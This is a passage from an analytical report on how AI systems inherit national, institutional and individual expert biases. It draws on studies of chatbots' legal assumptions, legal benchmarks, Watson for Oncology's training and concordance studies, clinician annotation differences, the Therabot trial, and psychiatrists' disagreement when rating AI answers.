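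The losses are modest, only one or two points in the smaller version, and the scores are reported without margins of error. The further training also taught some legal language that is useful across countries, since the larger model's score on naming sections of contracts rose from 16% to 40%. Still, the researchers compared the same model before and after a change of corpus, which provides stronger evidence of cause than an audit of a finished chatbot can.

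### Which country's law a chatbot assumes

People who ask about overtime or pensions often forget to say where they live. *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?* (Wang and Suresh, 2026) tests how chatbots answer such questions. Wang and Suresh wrote 60 short prompts on subjects such as the minimum wage, unemployment insurance and tax filing, removed the names of countries, statutes and agencies, and produced matching versions in English and Chinese. Seven general-purpose models, four American and three Chinese, answered every prompt under three conditions: with no added instruction, with an instruction to be helpful, direct and concise, and with an instruction to give only the single best answer.

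That produced 2,520 answers. A bilingual annotator, who could not see which model had written what, recorded the country whose framework each answer used. A second coder checked 150 of them and agreed on 83.3%, a kappa of 0.78. Pooling the published figures across the seven models gives these shares:

| Prompt language and instruction | US framework | Chinese framework | Another single country or region | Several compared | No particular country |
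|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English, none added | 23.6% | 3.6% | 1.2% | 46.2% | 25.5% |
| English, single answer | 74.5% | 0.7% | 16.0% | 0.5% | 8.3% |
| Chinese, none added | 1.0% | 51.0% | 0.2% | 12.4% | 35.5% |
| Chinese, single answer | 2.4% | 53.3% | 1.0% | 0.5% | 42.9% |

With no added instruction, most English answers compared several countries or stayed general. Requiring a single answer tripled the share that used American law, even though the instruction contained no information about the user. In Chinese, it made little difference, because about half the answers already assumed China and most of the others still named no country. The "helpful" instruction barely changed the share for either country.

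Language mattered more than the developer's nationality. Claude Haiku 4.5, an American model, used a US framework in 43% of its English answers and in none of its Chinese ones. DeepSeek, a Chinese model, used a Chinese framework in 48% of its Chinese answers but only 7% of its English ones. All seven models moved in the same direction under all three conditions.

Some of these guesses are sensible, because the prompts contained a few hints about the country. The Chinese prompts used simplified characters, which are standard in mainland China, and one used the mainland term for a type of administrative appeal. The English prompts used the American spelling "labor". A model that followed these hints would be right for many users, but wrong for a Chinese speaker in Vancouver asking about Canadian unemployment insurance. A newcomer to Canada would find it hard to notice the mistake.

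The prompts were also bare noun phrases, such as "Minimum wage setting mechanisms". A real user would probably give more detail, and a model in a real conversation could ask which country applies. The audit covers only two languages, and one person coded nearly all the answers. It measures default answers but cannot separate the effect of training text from that of later feedback, translation or hidden instructions that companies add to their products.

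Wang and Suresh cite a trade magazine's report that Canadian accountants spent the 2026 tax season correcting AI-generated advice that applied US rules to Canadian taxpayers. They also cite a British guide to employment disputes, which warns that chatbots apply foreign law and miss tribunal deadlines. These accounts show that AI systems sometimes apply the wrong country's law, but not how often.

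### American facts in other languages

*Location Not Found* (Mor-Lan, Goldman and colleagues, 2026) tested 32 general-purpose models on 44 questions whose answers depend on the country, including questions about tax dates, emergency numbers, mains voltage and the legal drinking age. Annotators translated the questions into 12 languages and supplied the correct answers for 49 places, 2,156 in all. The language of each question was the only clue to the country.

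The study counted how often replies in languages other than English included the American answer, then subtracted the rate expected by coincidence, since the American answer is sometimes also the correct local one. For example, the study gives Indonesia's drinking age as 21, the same as America's, so a reply of "21" in Indonesian could reflect either country's law. The American answer appeared in 50% of replies, against an expected 26%. The excess ranged from about zero for Falcon 3 to 42 percentage points for Grok 4.

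Much of this excess did little harm. In 17.5% of replies, the model gave a correct local answer and unnecessarily added the American one. A question in Korean about dialling codes, for example, got the codes for Korea, the United States and Japan. In 8.7%, several answers were valid in places where the language is spoken, and the model chose the one that suited the United States. A Spanish speaker who asked for the emergency number might get 911, which works in Mexico but is not Spain's number. In 6.5%, the American answer replaced the local one. Asked in French when "the constitution" was signed, one model gave the date of the US Constitution.

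These results seem to conflict with Wang and Suresh's, where Chinese prompts hardly ever produced American law, probably mainly because the two studies counted answers differently. Wang and Suresh put answers that listed several countries in a separate category, whereas Mor-Lan and colleagues counted any reply that included the American fact. Both findings can be true if models mostly answer for the country that the language suggests and then mention the United States as well.

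Training text does not explain all of the bias toward American answers. The researchers compared several open models before and after their developers trained them to follow instructions. After this training, the models included American answers more often, largely because they listed more answers per question (a correlation of 0.95). They were also fairer to small countries that share a language with a big one. Naming the country in the question did not remove the bias. Among models that then answered more than 70% of questions correctly, American answers made up a larger share of the more accurate models' mistakes. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, scored the answers, and its scores matched human judgements on 92% of 80 replies.

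### What civil-law exams show

Knowing which country's law applies helps only if the model knows that law. *TW-LegalBench* (Chen, Yeh and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on the law of Taiwan, which has a civil-law system. The test included 16,493 multiple-choice questions from official exams, 117 essay questions from the exams for lawyers, judges and prosecutors, and 535 criminal cases in which the model had to predict the outcome and cite the articles that applied. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones would probably score higher.

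The best model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, answered 81% of the multiple-choice questions correctly. On the essays, five models passed the threshold for lawyers, but none reached the much higher one for judges and prosecutors. The comparison with human scores is rough because two AI models graded these essays, while people graded the human candidates' essays.

Citing the right article of law was far harder. Claude Sonnet 4.5 cited the correct article in 5.7% of its citations, and 24.1% pointed to provisions that do not exist. The highest score, 9.9%, came from a small model trained on Taiwanese text, which had done poorly on the exams. Chen and colleagues attribute its success to memorised judgments. In a system where judges start from the article, a plausible argument under the wrong article is a serious fault, and training on more foreign case law won't correct it.

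All 13 models got one exam question wrong. In it, a widower gives one son NT$1.5 million to study abroad and the other NT$1.5 million to open a shop, then dies leaving NT$3 million. Eleven models split the NT$3 million equally and gave the student NT$1.5 million. Taiwan's Civil Code treats money for starting a business as an advance on the inheritance, but not money for study. The shop money is therefore added back to the estate, which becomes NT$4.5 million, and the student's half is NT$2.25 million.

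The models missed a local rule, but this doesn't show that they applied another country's. To show that, the wrong options would have to come from named legal systems, as they came from named medical systems in the test of Tibetan medicine. A smaller experiment in the same study comes closer to showing it. The researchers translated the 2024 questions into English and gave them to GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model. Overall accuracy barely changed, but the model did better on an act about officials' declarations of property, which borrows from American ethics law, and worse on tax codes and other rules that depend on local thresholds. The effect of using English seems to depend on how closely Taiwan's law resembles America's.

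Results from Poland, another civil-law country, point to the same gap between knowing rules and reasoning with them. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam* (2025) reports that models averaged 72% for factual correctness and less than 40% for legal reasoning on the qualifying exam for the chamber that hears appeals over public contracts.

### Different readings of the same rule

Lawyers within one country also disagree about how to read a rule. Suppose a park bans vehicles and an ambulance drives in to reach an injured child. A textualist, who goes by the ordinary meaning of the words, may say the ban applies because an ambulance is a vehicle. A purposivist, who asks what the rule is for, will probably say it was never meant to keep out ambulances. On constitutional questions, originalists look to what the text meant when it was adopted, while others accept that its meaning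 can develop over time. Each method has competent defenders, so a system that always used one would show inherited bias even if it never misquoted a statute.

In an insurance case about an in-ground trampoline, US appeals judge Kevin Newsom asked ChatGPT for the ordinary meaning of "landscaping", though the answer did not decide the case. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) objects that the question assumes there is one correct meaning and that the model can supply it. In *LLMs in Interpreting Legal Documents*, Corbo (2026) reports that ChatGPT described only a sled when asked for the ordinary meaning of "toboggan", although in parts of the United States the word means a woollen cap. The regional sense is correct but less common in text.

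Models tend to favour some ways of reading law even when no method is specified. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) compared how models read written rules by default with how they read them when told to follow each of twelve interpretive strategies. The default readings most often resembled those produced by strategies that widen a rule's scope, and seldom those produced by strategies that narrow it. The pattern varied from rule to rule, so it is a tendency rather than consistent adherence to one school of interpretation.

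Asking a second chatbot a legal question may not produce a different answer. *Generative Gap Filling* (2026) found that people disagree with one another about legal questions much more than models do, even when the models come from different companies. But models do sometimes disagree. In *By Their Fruits You Will Know Them* (2026), nine models each translated ten provisions of EU law into formal logic, and software then searched for cases on which the translations conflicted. The models split about evenly over whether the EU's AI Act forbids police from using a system that sorts people by race based on biometric data. Legal commentators also disagree about this, but someone who consulted only one model would get only one of the two answers.

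The choice of product can then settle a legal argument without anyone noticing. Lawyers have long disagreed about whether a contract is a promise that a party ought to keep or an option to perform or pay damages. Rizner, who works for the legal software company Filevine, argues in *The AI's Philosophy of Contract* that picking a model now means taking a side in that dispute.

### GPT-4 and the Italian Constitution

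*Legal Minds, Algorithmic Decisions* (Bignotti and Camassa, 2024) provides the most detailed measurement of a model's preference between ways of reading a constitution. The researchers chose 17 rulings of the Italian Constitutional Court, from 1975 to 2023, on subjects such as assisted reproduction, same-sex parenthood and the end of life. In each case, an applicant challenges a law as unconstitutional, the State usually defends it, and the Court decides. The researchers had GPT-4 extract each side's arguments, then gave it the background of each case and asked it five times for its own position.

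To compare the arguments, they turned each into a list of numbers, using a text model they had trained to place agreeing arguments close together and opposed ones far apart. They measured the cosine distance between the lists, which is 0 when two lists point in the same direction and grows as their directions diverge. On average, GPT-4's arguments were 0.23 from the applicant's, 0.41 from the Court's and 0.66 from the State's. GPT-4's arguments stayed close to the applicant's even when the Court rejected the challenge, and in those cases their distance from the Court's rose to 0.53.

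Bignotti and Camassa conclude that GPT-4 favours progressive readings of the Constitution. They also read the answers themselves and found that GPT-4 tended to argue one side without weighing the other. Its answers on embryo research, for instance, did not address the trade-off between protecting embryos and advancing science.

The distances have another possible explanation. Both versions of the case background included the question before the Court, which is the applicant's challenge, and the applicants were usually on the progressive side. A model that tends to agree with whoever raises the complaint would get similar scores. Testing cases with conservative applicants would distinguish the two explanations. The prompt also asked for a single definite position, which discourages balance, and the study covers only one model, now well out of date.

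### Models compared with human judges

Other experiments test whether models decide as judges do. Formalists hold that a judge should apply the legal rules and set other considerations aside. Legal realists reply that fairness, experience and social setting also shape decisions, whatever the written opinion says. In *Judge AI* (2025), Posner and Saran used GPT-4o to repeat an experiment in which 31 US federal judges ruled on an appeal in a simulated war-crimes case. The experiment varied how sympathetic the defendant seemed and whether the lower court had followed precedent. Sympathy swayed the judges, but GPT-4o responded strongly to precedent and not to sympathy, as law students had. Posner and Saran changed its instructions but could not get it to behave more like the judges.

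University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?* reports an April 2026 lecture in which Posner described another experiment, on the rules that decide whose law governs a cross-border dispute. Human judges reached inconsistent results and made some errors, while the AI models applied the rules consistently and without mistakes. Models can evidently handle questions of jurisdiction well when they have the facts, even though they guess when a user doesn't name the country.

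Posner attributes the models' formalism to their learning the "official story" of law. In published opinions, judges justify their decisions with rules and precedents, and rarely admit that they felt sorry for someone. Law students learn largely from the same opinions, which would explain their resemblance to the models, although neither experiment tested the effect of training text directly. It is also debatable whether formalism was a fault here, since many lawyers would say that a defendant should not win a war-crimes appeal for being likeable. The objection to formalism is stronger where the law requires discretion, as in deciding what is best for a child.

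Newer models vary in how formalist they are. *JusticeAxis* (2026) classifies each model's judgments as closest to a target judgment, a rigid application of the rules, or discretion without legal grounds. Claude Sonnet 5 matched the target in 84% of cases, was too rigid in 12% and lacked legal grounds in 4%. Gemini 3.8 Flash matched it in 91%, with its errors split almost evenly between the two types. Smaller open models mostly erred towards discretion without legal grounds. Gemma 4 31B, for example, made that error in 45% of cases and was too rigid in 20%.

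Access to legal sources changed the kind of error as well as the number. When Qwen3.8-27B could search for law, its share of target judgments rose from 55% to 80% and its share of ungrounded ones fell from 30% to 2%. Rigid judgments rose slightly, from 15% to 18%, well within the margin of error. Retrieval gave the model rules to apply but apparently didn't help it judge when to soften them. Because the benchmark sets a target for every case, it counts departures as mistakes and cannot show which of two respectable schools of interpretation a model favours.

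### A wrong rule and a disputed reading

In medicine, advice that reflects another country's habits is often still usable. For example, an American recommendation of CBT for depression is usable in England because NICE also accepts that treatment. But an American tax filing deadline has no force in Canada, and no competent Canadian accountant would defend it. A tester who knows where the user lives can therefore use an answer key to catch rules from the wrong country.

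An answer key cannot settle a disputed reading of a rule, even when the rule comes from the right country. When GPT-4 took the applicants' side against Italy's laws on assisted reproduction, it adopted positions that competent lawyers had argued and that the Court sometimes accepted. Any one of those answers could be sound legal opinion, so a tester can detect the bias only by comparing many answers and finding that they regularly leave out the other side's case.

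## When a few experts supply the examples: Watson for Oncology and after

A large collection of text contains the views of thousands of writers, so one oncologist's habits hardly affect what a model learns from it. Those habits matter far more when she supplies the training examples. A developer may have only a few hundred examples, all from one or two people, and the system learns to decide cases as those people would.

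Each example pairs a description of a case with an expert's decision. The training program adjusts the model until its outputs match those decisions as closely as possible. If an oncologist gives a harsh three-drug chemotherapy to patients under 70 and a milder treatment to everyone else, the model will learn to switch treatments at about 70. The examples leave out her reason, which could be a clinical trial, her hospital's custom or one bad experience with a patient of 71.

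Each expert decision counts for more when there are few examples. If treatment depends on four stages of cancer, two age groups, two levels of fitness and three kinds of earlier treatment, there are 48 kinds of patient (4 × 2 × 2 × 3). A hundred examples provide about two for each kind, so an expert's view of one patient can determine the system's advice for every similar patient.

### How doctors trained Watson for Oncology

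The best-documented case is Watson for Oncology, a cancer-treatment adviser from the computer company IBM that predates today's large language models. In 2012, IBM signed an agreement with Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center, a leading cancer hospital in New York. It began selling the product about three years later. A doctor entered a patient's details, and the software sorted possible treatments into three groups: green for recommended, orange for worth considering and red for not recommended. By 2018, IBM said 230 hospitals were using it.

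The health news outlet STAT watched one training session, on bladder cancer, for an investigation that Scientific American republished as *IBM Pitched Its Watson Supercomputer as a Revolution in Cancer Care*. Three oncologists from the New York hospital, meeting with five IBM engineers, had to choose a treatment for patients whose cancer had survived six rounds of chemotherapy. The surgeon said that removing the bladder seldom cured such patients. Someone suggested more chemotherapy combined with radiation. The radiation specialist pointed out that they did not have a randomised trial to support every decision, but they still had to pick a colour for each treatment.

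Andrew Seidman, one of the lead trainers, defended this by arguing that the hospital's extensive experience was the next best thing to randomised trials, and called the result "a very unapologetic bias". He had a point, because a doctor who sees a rare cancer once a year can learn from specialists who have treated it for decades. But the training taught Watson which treatments those specialists preferred, without taking into account whether their patients survived.

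Many customers did not know whose preferences Watson's recommendations reflected. A doctor at a Florida hospital told patients that Watson was like "a worldwide consultation". Deborah DiSanzo, who ran IBM's health division, said that the amount of data took the bias out, though IBM later claimed that she meant Watson in general. Watson's training by the New York doctors determined each recommendation, and the software searched a large medical literature only for studies to display beside it. Taewoo Kang, a Korean breast surgeon, found that Watson sometimes recommended a taxane, a type of chemotherapy, for patients whose cancer had not reached the lymph nodes, and supported the recommendation with a study of patients whose cancer had reached them.

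STAT's *IBM's Watson supercomputer recommended 'unsafe and incorrect' cancer treatments, internal documents show* (2018) describes presentations that Andrew Norden, deputy chief health officer of IBM's health division, gave in June and July 2017. According to his slides, one or two doctors trained the system for each type of cancer by writing recommendations for "synthetic" cases, meaning patients they had invented. The number of cases ranged from 106 for ovarian cancer to 635 for lung cancer, and nobody had consulted a statistician about how many the system needed. Norden also noted that the hospital's advice differed in places from the widely used American guidelines of the National Comprehensive Cancer Network (NCCN).

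The hospital told STAT that it had begun with real patients' records in 2014 and that IBM then judged invented cases more suitable. The hospital said that cancer treatment changes so fast that old records do not show the newest standards, and that invented cases could include a wider range of treatments than its own patients had received. The first reason is sound, since a model trained on lung cancer records from 2010 would recommend the drugs of 2010. The second is weaker because one or two doctors can add only the treatments they think worth adding, whereas the hospital's records would at least have reflected the choices of everyone who treated patients there.

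In the most alarming example in the slides, Watson recommended chemotherapy with bevacizumab for a 65-year-old man with lung cancer and severe bleeding, although bevacizumab carries a warning against use in patients with serious bleeding. The hospital said it believed this advice arose during testing and that no real patient had received it, and STAT found no mention of harm to patients in the slides. The advice was an error rather than inherited bias, because no professional tradition supports giving bevacizumab to such a patient.

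### Agreement with doctors in other countries

Hospitals that tried Watson usually measured concordance, the share of cases in which its recommendation matched their own doctors' choice. *A meta-analysis of Watson for Oncology in clinical application* (Zhou, Zeng and Li, 2021) pooled nine studies from China, South Korea and India, with 2,463 patients. The local team's choice was one of Watson's green options for 52.74% of patients. In the eight studies that also counted orange options (1,807 patients), concordance was 81.52%.

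Both figures are accurate, so people can quote whichever supports their case. The higher one includes orange options, so it measures how often Watson rated the local treatment as acceptable at all. Inherited bias would more directly affect how often Watson put that treatment in its top group, which the lower figure measures by counting only green options.

Agreement between doctors and Watson also varied widely around these averages. *Leveraging artificial intelligence to support surgical oncology multidisciplinary team decision-making* (Wu, Aseem and colleagues, 2026) reviews 26 studies of Watson from five countries and gives a range from 23.2%, among 95 Korean women with breast cancer, to 95.83%. Its own table contains a lower figure, 11.9% for stomach cancer. Both this figure and the 95.83% come from a single Chinese study, in which doctors agreed with Watson on 23 of 24 ovarian cancers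 but only 5 of 42 stomach cancers.

Zhou and colleagues attribute the poor results for stomach cancer to large differences between Chinese and American surgery and follow-up treatment. They expect better agreement on colon cancer, where the two countries' practices are more alike. This explanation is only partly convincing, because the same Chinese study found 40% agreement on colon cancer. However, it included only 25 colon cancer patients.

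European hospitals were harder to persuade. Oncologists at one Danish hospital agreed with Watson in about 33% of cases, and the hospital decided not to buy it. Leif Jensen, who directed the centre that included the oncology department, complained to STAT that Watson gave too much weight to American studies and too little to large trials from elsewhere. A hospital manager in Taiwan expected fewer problems because doctors there followed the same guidelines as American doctors, although the Taiwanese doctors often gave lower doses to limit side effects.

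### Why Korean doctors chose differently

Two studies from Gachon University Gil Medical Center, the first Korean hospital to introduce Watson, explain the disagreements in detail. Choi, Chung and colleagues (2019), in *Concordance Rate between Clinicians and Watson for Oncology*, compared its advice with the hospital team's for 65 patients with advanced stomach cancer. The team chose a green option for 27 patients (41.5%) and a green or orange one for 57 (87.7%). The paper lists a reason for each of the 38 cases in which the team's choice was not green:

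| Situation | Watson's top choice | What the patient or team preferred | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| After surgery to remove the cancer | Chemotherapy with radiation | S-1 alone | 13 |
| After surgery, locally advanced cancer | Capecitabine and oxaliplatin | S-1 alone | 6 |
| Cancer that had spread | A three-drug regimen or FOLFOX | Cisplatin with one other drug | 11 |
| Patient wanted to join a trial | Standard treatment | The trial | 3 |
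| Insurance did not cover the drug | A biologic drug | To go without it | 3 |
| Complex medical history | Ramucirumab and paclitaxel | Radiation, or a treatment that had worked before | 2 |

Half of the mismatches, 19 cases, involved S-1, a chemotherapy that is routine in Korea but not in the United States. Choi and colleagues note that after surgery, American patients generally receive chemotherapy with radiation, whereas Korean patients receive chemotherapy alone. These cases are the study's clearest sign of inherited bias, because two groups of competent specialists had settled on different treatments for the same disease. The 11 cases in the third row are harder to interpret because the paper describes all of them as positive for HER2, a protein that affects drug choice, but reports only nine HER2-positive patients in the whole sample.

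Kim, Woo and colleagues (2019), in *Early experience with Watson for oncology in Korean patients with colorectal cancer*, found a similar pattern among 69 patients. The Korean team agreed with Watson's green options in 46.4% of cases and with green or orange ones in 87.0%. The team's choices complied with the American NCCN guidelines in 97.1% of cases, compared with 88.4% for Watson's green options.

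The Korean doctors could depart from Watson's recommendations and still follow American standards, because the guidelines accept several treatments for most patients. Watson tended to rank older regimens above those containing oxaliplatin or bevacizumab, for example, and did not recommend oxaliplatin for patients over 70 because of the risk of nerve damage. The researchers suggest that this ranking came from the New York hospital's cases, but they could not check because IBM kept the scoring method secret.

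Some disagreements between Watson and doctors came from outdated advice and had little to do with medical opinion. Wu and colleagues describe a Korean study of 656 patients with colon cancer, during which the national insurance system began to pay for biologic drugs. Korean doctors started prescribing them, but Watson continued to recommend the older chemotherapy because its trainers had not kept up with the change. Agreement on treatment for cancers that had spread fell from 64.2% to 20.3%.

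A missing local drug can have an equally large effect. In a Chinese study of 149 patients with lung cancer, agreement was 65.8%, but the researchers calculated that it would have been 93.2% if Watson had listed two drugs that Chinese doctors use in place of Western ones. IBM could have filled this gap in the product's catalogue without persuading the New York doctors to change their minds.

In a study of 102 Chinese women whose breast cancer had spread, doctors followed one of Watson's green or orange options in only 27.5% of cases. About two-fifths of the disagreements arose because a class of drugs that Watson recommended was not yet available in China. In slightly more than half, the doctors preferred different chemotherapy, most often a combination where Watson recommended a single drug. Only these disagreements over preference could reveal a difference between professional traditions.

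### What a concordance figure leaves out

Concordance measures correctness only if the doctors used for comparison are right, because a system and a hospital that make the same mistake will still agree. The Danish figure of 33% also doesn't show that Watson was wrong two-thirds of the time, since Watson and the doctors may both have chosen treatments that competent oncologists would defend.

Kim and colleagues acknowledge that agreement does not show whether patients live longer. Some studies did measure survival. In a Chinese study of stomach cancer, patients whose treatment matched Watson's advice survived for an average of 30.0 months, compared with 16.4 months for the others. This is weak evidence that following Watson helped, because patients were not randomly assigned to follow its advice. Wu and colleagues warn of this problem in a similar study of colorectal cancer, where patients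 with advanced disease died sooner and were less likely to receive a treatment that Watson favoured.

Agreement also means less if the doctors have already seen Watson's answer. Choi and colleagues write in one place that the Korean team had chosen its treatments beforehand, and in another that it made its final decision with reference to Watson's options. Uhn Lee, who ran the hospital's Watson programme and co-authored the study, told STAT that the software's advice appeared on a large screen while five doctors discussed the case with the patient. He said the advice strongly influenced their decisions and made it easier for junior doctors to challenge their seniors. That may be good for patients, but it also makes high agreement more likely.

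An American study gives a better idea of which doctors are most open to influence. In *Differential impact of cognitive computing augmented by real world evidence*, McNamara, Goldberg and colleagues (2019) gave oncologists at a New Jersey hospital descriptions of 88 real patients with breast cancer. Several of the researchers worked for IBM or for Cota, its partner in the product, and Norden was a co-author. Ten oncologists who specialised in other cancers chose a green or orange option 75.5% of the time before they saw Watson's advice and 95.3% afterwards. The rate for three breast cancer specialists barely changed, from 89.7% to 88.5%.

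Watson may have improved the non-specialists' decisions, as the researchers conclude, but they measured improvement by agreement with Watson's own list, so the figure would have risen just as much if the advice had been bad. The non-specialists were the doctors least able to tell a well-supported recommendation from a New York custom, and they followed Watson most.

One of the three specialists had worked at Memorial Sloan Kettering. She chose a green option in 84% of cases, compared with 75% for her colleagues. Inherited bias would produce a difference like this, but with only three specialists it could easily be chance (p = 0.1).

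STAT reported an extreme case at a hospital in Mongolia with no cancer specialists, where doctors followed Watson almost 100% of the time. Concordance there could not measure Watson's quality or bias, because there was no independent opinion to compare its advice with. Patients may still have benefited greatly, since their alternative was a generalist with little or no cancer training. Advice that reflected one American hospital's preferences was probably much better than that.

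Norden had told colleagues that IBM's concordance studies were "designed in a way that makes negative findings unlikely". He proposed training Watson on more cases, or starting from standard guidelines adapted to each location and labelling the New York hospital's own approaches as the hospital's. IBM told STAT in 2018 that it had issued 11 software releases in a year and added national guidelines for several cancers. STAT could not determine whether IBM had adopted Norden's proposals.

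### Eleven consultants and eleven models

Testing whether a model has picked up an expert's habits requires changing the expert while keeping the patients and the software the same. Sylolypavan, Sleeman and colleagues (2023) came close to this in *The impact of inconsistent human annotations on AI driven clinical decision making*. Eleven intensive-care consultants at a Glasgow hospital each rated the same 60 patient records on a scale from A (relatively stable) to E (severely unstable). The records contained six measurements, including heart rate, blood pressure and doses of two drugs that support the circulation.

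The researchers trained a separate model on each consultant's ratings, then ran all 11 models on 2,600 records from a different intensive-care database. Half of the records came from the last hour before a patient left intensive care alive, and half from the last hour before a patient died.

The models often disagreed about the same patients. Kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, averaged 0.255 across pairs of models and ranged from −0.01 to 0.48. Other standard learning methods gave comparable results, so the choice of method doesn't explain the disagreement. The model trained on Consultant 10's ratings was the least likely to rate patients as ready to leave, while the models trained on Consultant 2's and Consultant 4's ratings were the most likely.

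Consultants 2 and 8 provide the best evidence that personal habits carried over. Their models were among the best at reproducing the ratings they had learned from, which suggests that both consultants followed fairly steady rules. But the rules were different:

| Rating | Consultant 2 | Consultant 2's model | Consultant 8 | Consultant 8's model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C (middle of the scale) | 3.3% | 1.4% | 36.7% | 12.5% |
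| E (most severe) | 10.0% | 11.2% | 1.7% | 1.5% |

Consultant 2 rarely used the middle of the scale and was fairly willing to use the top, while Consultant 8 did the opposite. On the new records, Consultant 2's model gave about 290 patients the most severe rating, and Consultant 8's gave it to about 40. A hospital that used such ratings to decide whom to treat first would get very different lists depending on which consultant had trained the model.

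The experiment has serious limits. Consultant 8 gave the most severe rating to only one of the sixty examples, a very small set to begin with, so Consultant 8's model had almost nothing from which to learn what a dying patient looks like. Most of the models performed poorly. Consultant 1's model gave the most severe rating to 229 of the 1,300 patients who were about to die. The consultants did not rate any case twice, so some of the differences between models may come from slips or chance rather than lasting habits. The consultants were also rating severity, not choosing between schools of medicine.

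All 11 consultants worked at the same hospital, so national or institutional tradition can't explain why their models differed. That is troubling for a product like Watson, in which one or two doctors supplied the examples for each type of cancer. Some of what foreign hospitals took for American practice, or for the custom of a famous hospital, may have been one oncologist's personal preference. A second group of trainers from the same hospital would have helped to distinguish personal preference from shared practice, although the developer would then have had to decide how to combine their answers.

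### A therapy chatbot that learned from written dialogues

Developers now shape language models with expert examples, often whole conversations. The experts who write these conversations teach the model which treatment to choose, and also when to ask a question, set homework or leave a subject alone. Therabot, the Dartmouth chatbot whose developers wrote their own therapy dialogues, is the best-tested system of this kind.

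The team has described uses that fit the CBT in those dialogues. In VTDigger's *Can a chatbot be a responsible therapist?* (2026), Michael Heinz, the psychiatrist who led the trial with Nicholas Jacobson, describes how a chatbot could accompany patients through exposure exercises between sessions. In these exercises, a standard part of CBT, patients gradually face what they fear.

For *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment* (2025), Heinz, Mackin, Trudeau and colleagues recruited 210 adults across the United States through advertisements on Meta's platforms. The participants had major depression, generalised anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder. The researchers randomly assigned people within each group to use Therabot or join a waiting list.

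Therabot's users improved more than people on the waiting list in all three groups, according to Psychiatric News' *Therapeutic Chatbot Shows Promise in Randomized Clinical Trial* (2025). Dartmouth's *Nicholas Jacobson Recognized for Foundational Therabot Trial* (2026) reports that users' symptoms fell by an average of 51% for depression, 31% for anxiety and 19% for eating concerns. Users spent an average of more than six hours with the chatbot and reported trusting it about as much as people trust a human professional.

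The percentages make the effect look larger than it was, because they compare users' condition with how they were at the start. People often join a trial when they feel especially bad and then improve some without treatment, so part of the improvement would probably have happened anyway. Jacobson told Medscape Medical News (2025) that the effects mirrored those of a "gold-standard dose" of treatment from human therapists. The trial had no group treated by humans, so that comparison depends on studies of other patients. It is also easy for a treatment to do better than a waiting list, which is the comparison used here and in many trials of CBT itself.

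Still, a randomised trial is far better evidence of benefit than any of Watson's concordance studies, because it measured what happened to patients. Older chatbots limited to CBT also seem to help. *Clinical Efficacy, Therapeutic Mechanisms, and Implementation Features of Cognitive Behavioral Therapy–Based Chatbots* (2025) reviews 14 studies and finds consistent short-term reductions in depression, with mixed results for anxiety. In the first randomised trial of such a chatbot, depression fell more among students who used Woebot for two weeks than among students who only received information. The difference was about 0.44 standard deviations, and the two groups did not differ significantly on anxiety.

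These results support CBT chatbots but don't show that CBT was the reason they worked. Heinz and colleagues designed Therabot to combine specific techniques with "nonspecific factors", such as feeling understood, that help patients in every kind of therapy. A chatbot trained on good psychodynamic or humanistic dialogues might have done just as well. To find out, researchers would have to train the same model separately on dialogues from two schools and randomly assign patients to the resulting chatbots.

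A newer trial, *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot* (2026), goes partway towards this by comparing three groups. One uses a chatbot trained in solution-focused brief therapy, which concentrates on a person's goals rather than the causes of their problems. Another uses a chatbot based on ChatGPT-4o without that training, and the third only fills in assessments. Comparing the two chatbots tests whether training in one tradition adds anything to a general model, although the participants were not seeking treatment. The researchers chose this therapy because its structured, goal-oriented conversations suit a chatbot. That is a reasonable way to design a product, but if other developers do the same, the therapies that are easiest to turn into software will spread whether or not they are the best for patients.

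For many people, the realistic alternative to a chatbot limited to one tradition is no therapy. Dartmouth cites an average of 1,600 patients with depression or anxiety for every available provider in the United States. Someone who has never had treatment could benefit from a competent CBT chatbot even if psychodynamic therapy would have suited them equally well. The limitation to one approach matters more to a patient who has already tried CBT without improving.

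## How far experts disagree when they judge AI answers

Experts also influence a system by judging answers that a model has written. Averaging several experts' scores reduces chance differences between them, but not disagreements about what makes a good answer.

Adding raters reduces the random error in an average score, but the average still depends on which experts the developer recruits. Suppose each psychiatrist's score varies randomly around her settled opinion by about 0.8 points. If they all share the same opinion, the average of four psychiatrists' scores will be off by about 0.4 points and the average of sixteen by about 0.2, because random error shrinks with the square root of the number of raters. Now suppose half of all psychiatrists want a chatbot to teach coping skills and would score an answer 4, while the other half want it to explore feelings and would score the same answer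 2. A large panel split evenly between the two groups will average about 3, a score neither group would give. If three-quarters of the panel come from the first group, the average will be about 3.5.

### Three psychiatrists and 360 answers

Jafari and colleagues investigated which kind of disagreement occurs in practice. They wrote messages from imaginary people with problems such as suicidal thoughts, psychosis, addiction and ADHD, varying how severe the problem was and how openly the person described it. Four general-purpose models (GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet, Grok-4 and Llama 3.2) each wrote 90 answers. Three psychiatrists spent 90 minutes together reviewing the rating scales and practising on other examples. Each then scored all 360 answers from 1 to 5 on eight factors, without knowing which model had written them.

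The table gives the single-rater ICC, a measure of agreement, and each psychiatrist's average score.

| Factor | ICC | Rater A | Rater B | Rater C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boundaries and disclaimers | 0.087 | 3.82 | 3.54 | 2.13 |
| Likelihood of harm | 0.161 | 4.33 | 3.96 | 4.78 |
| Severity of harm | 0.186 | 4.32 | 3.94 | 4.73 |
| Correctness | 0.204 | 4.28 | 3.78 | 3.79 |
| Empathy | 0.204 | 4.19 | 3.65 | 2.94 |
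| Relevance | 0.256 | 4.42 | 3.76 | 3.69 |
| Practical next steps | 0.274 | 4.20 | 3.73 | 3.51 |
| Active listening | 0.295 | 3.94 | 3.72 | 3.54 |

Every ICC is below 0.40, the usual minimum for acceptable agreement. Averaging the scores of k raters raises a single-rater ICC of r to kr / (1 + (k − 1)r), so a developer who wanted an ICC of 0.75 would need about eight psychiatrists for active listening and 32 for boundaries. Even then, the higher ICC would only mean that another panel with the same mix of opinions would produce similar averages.

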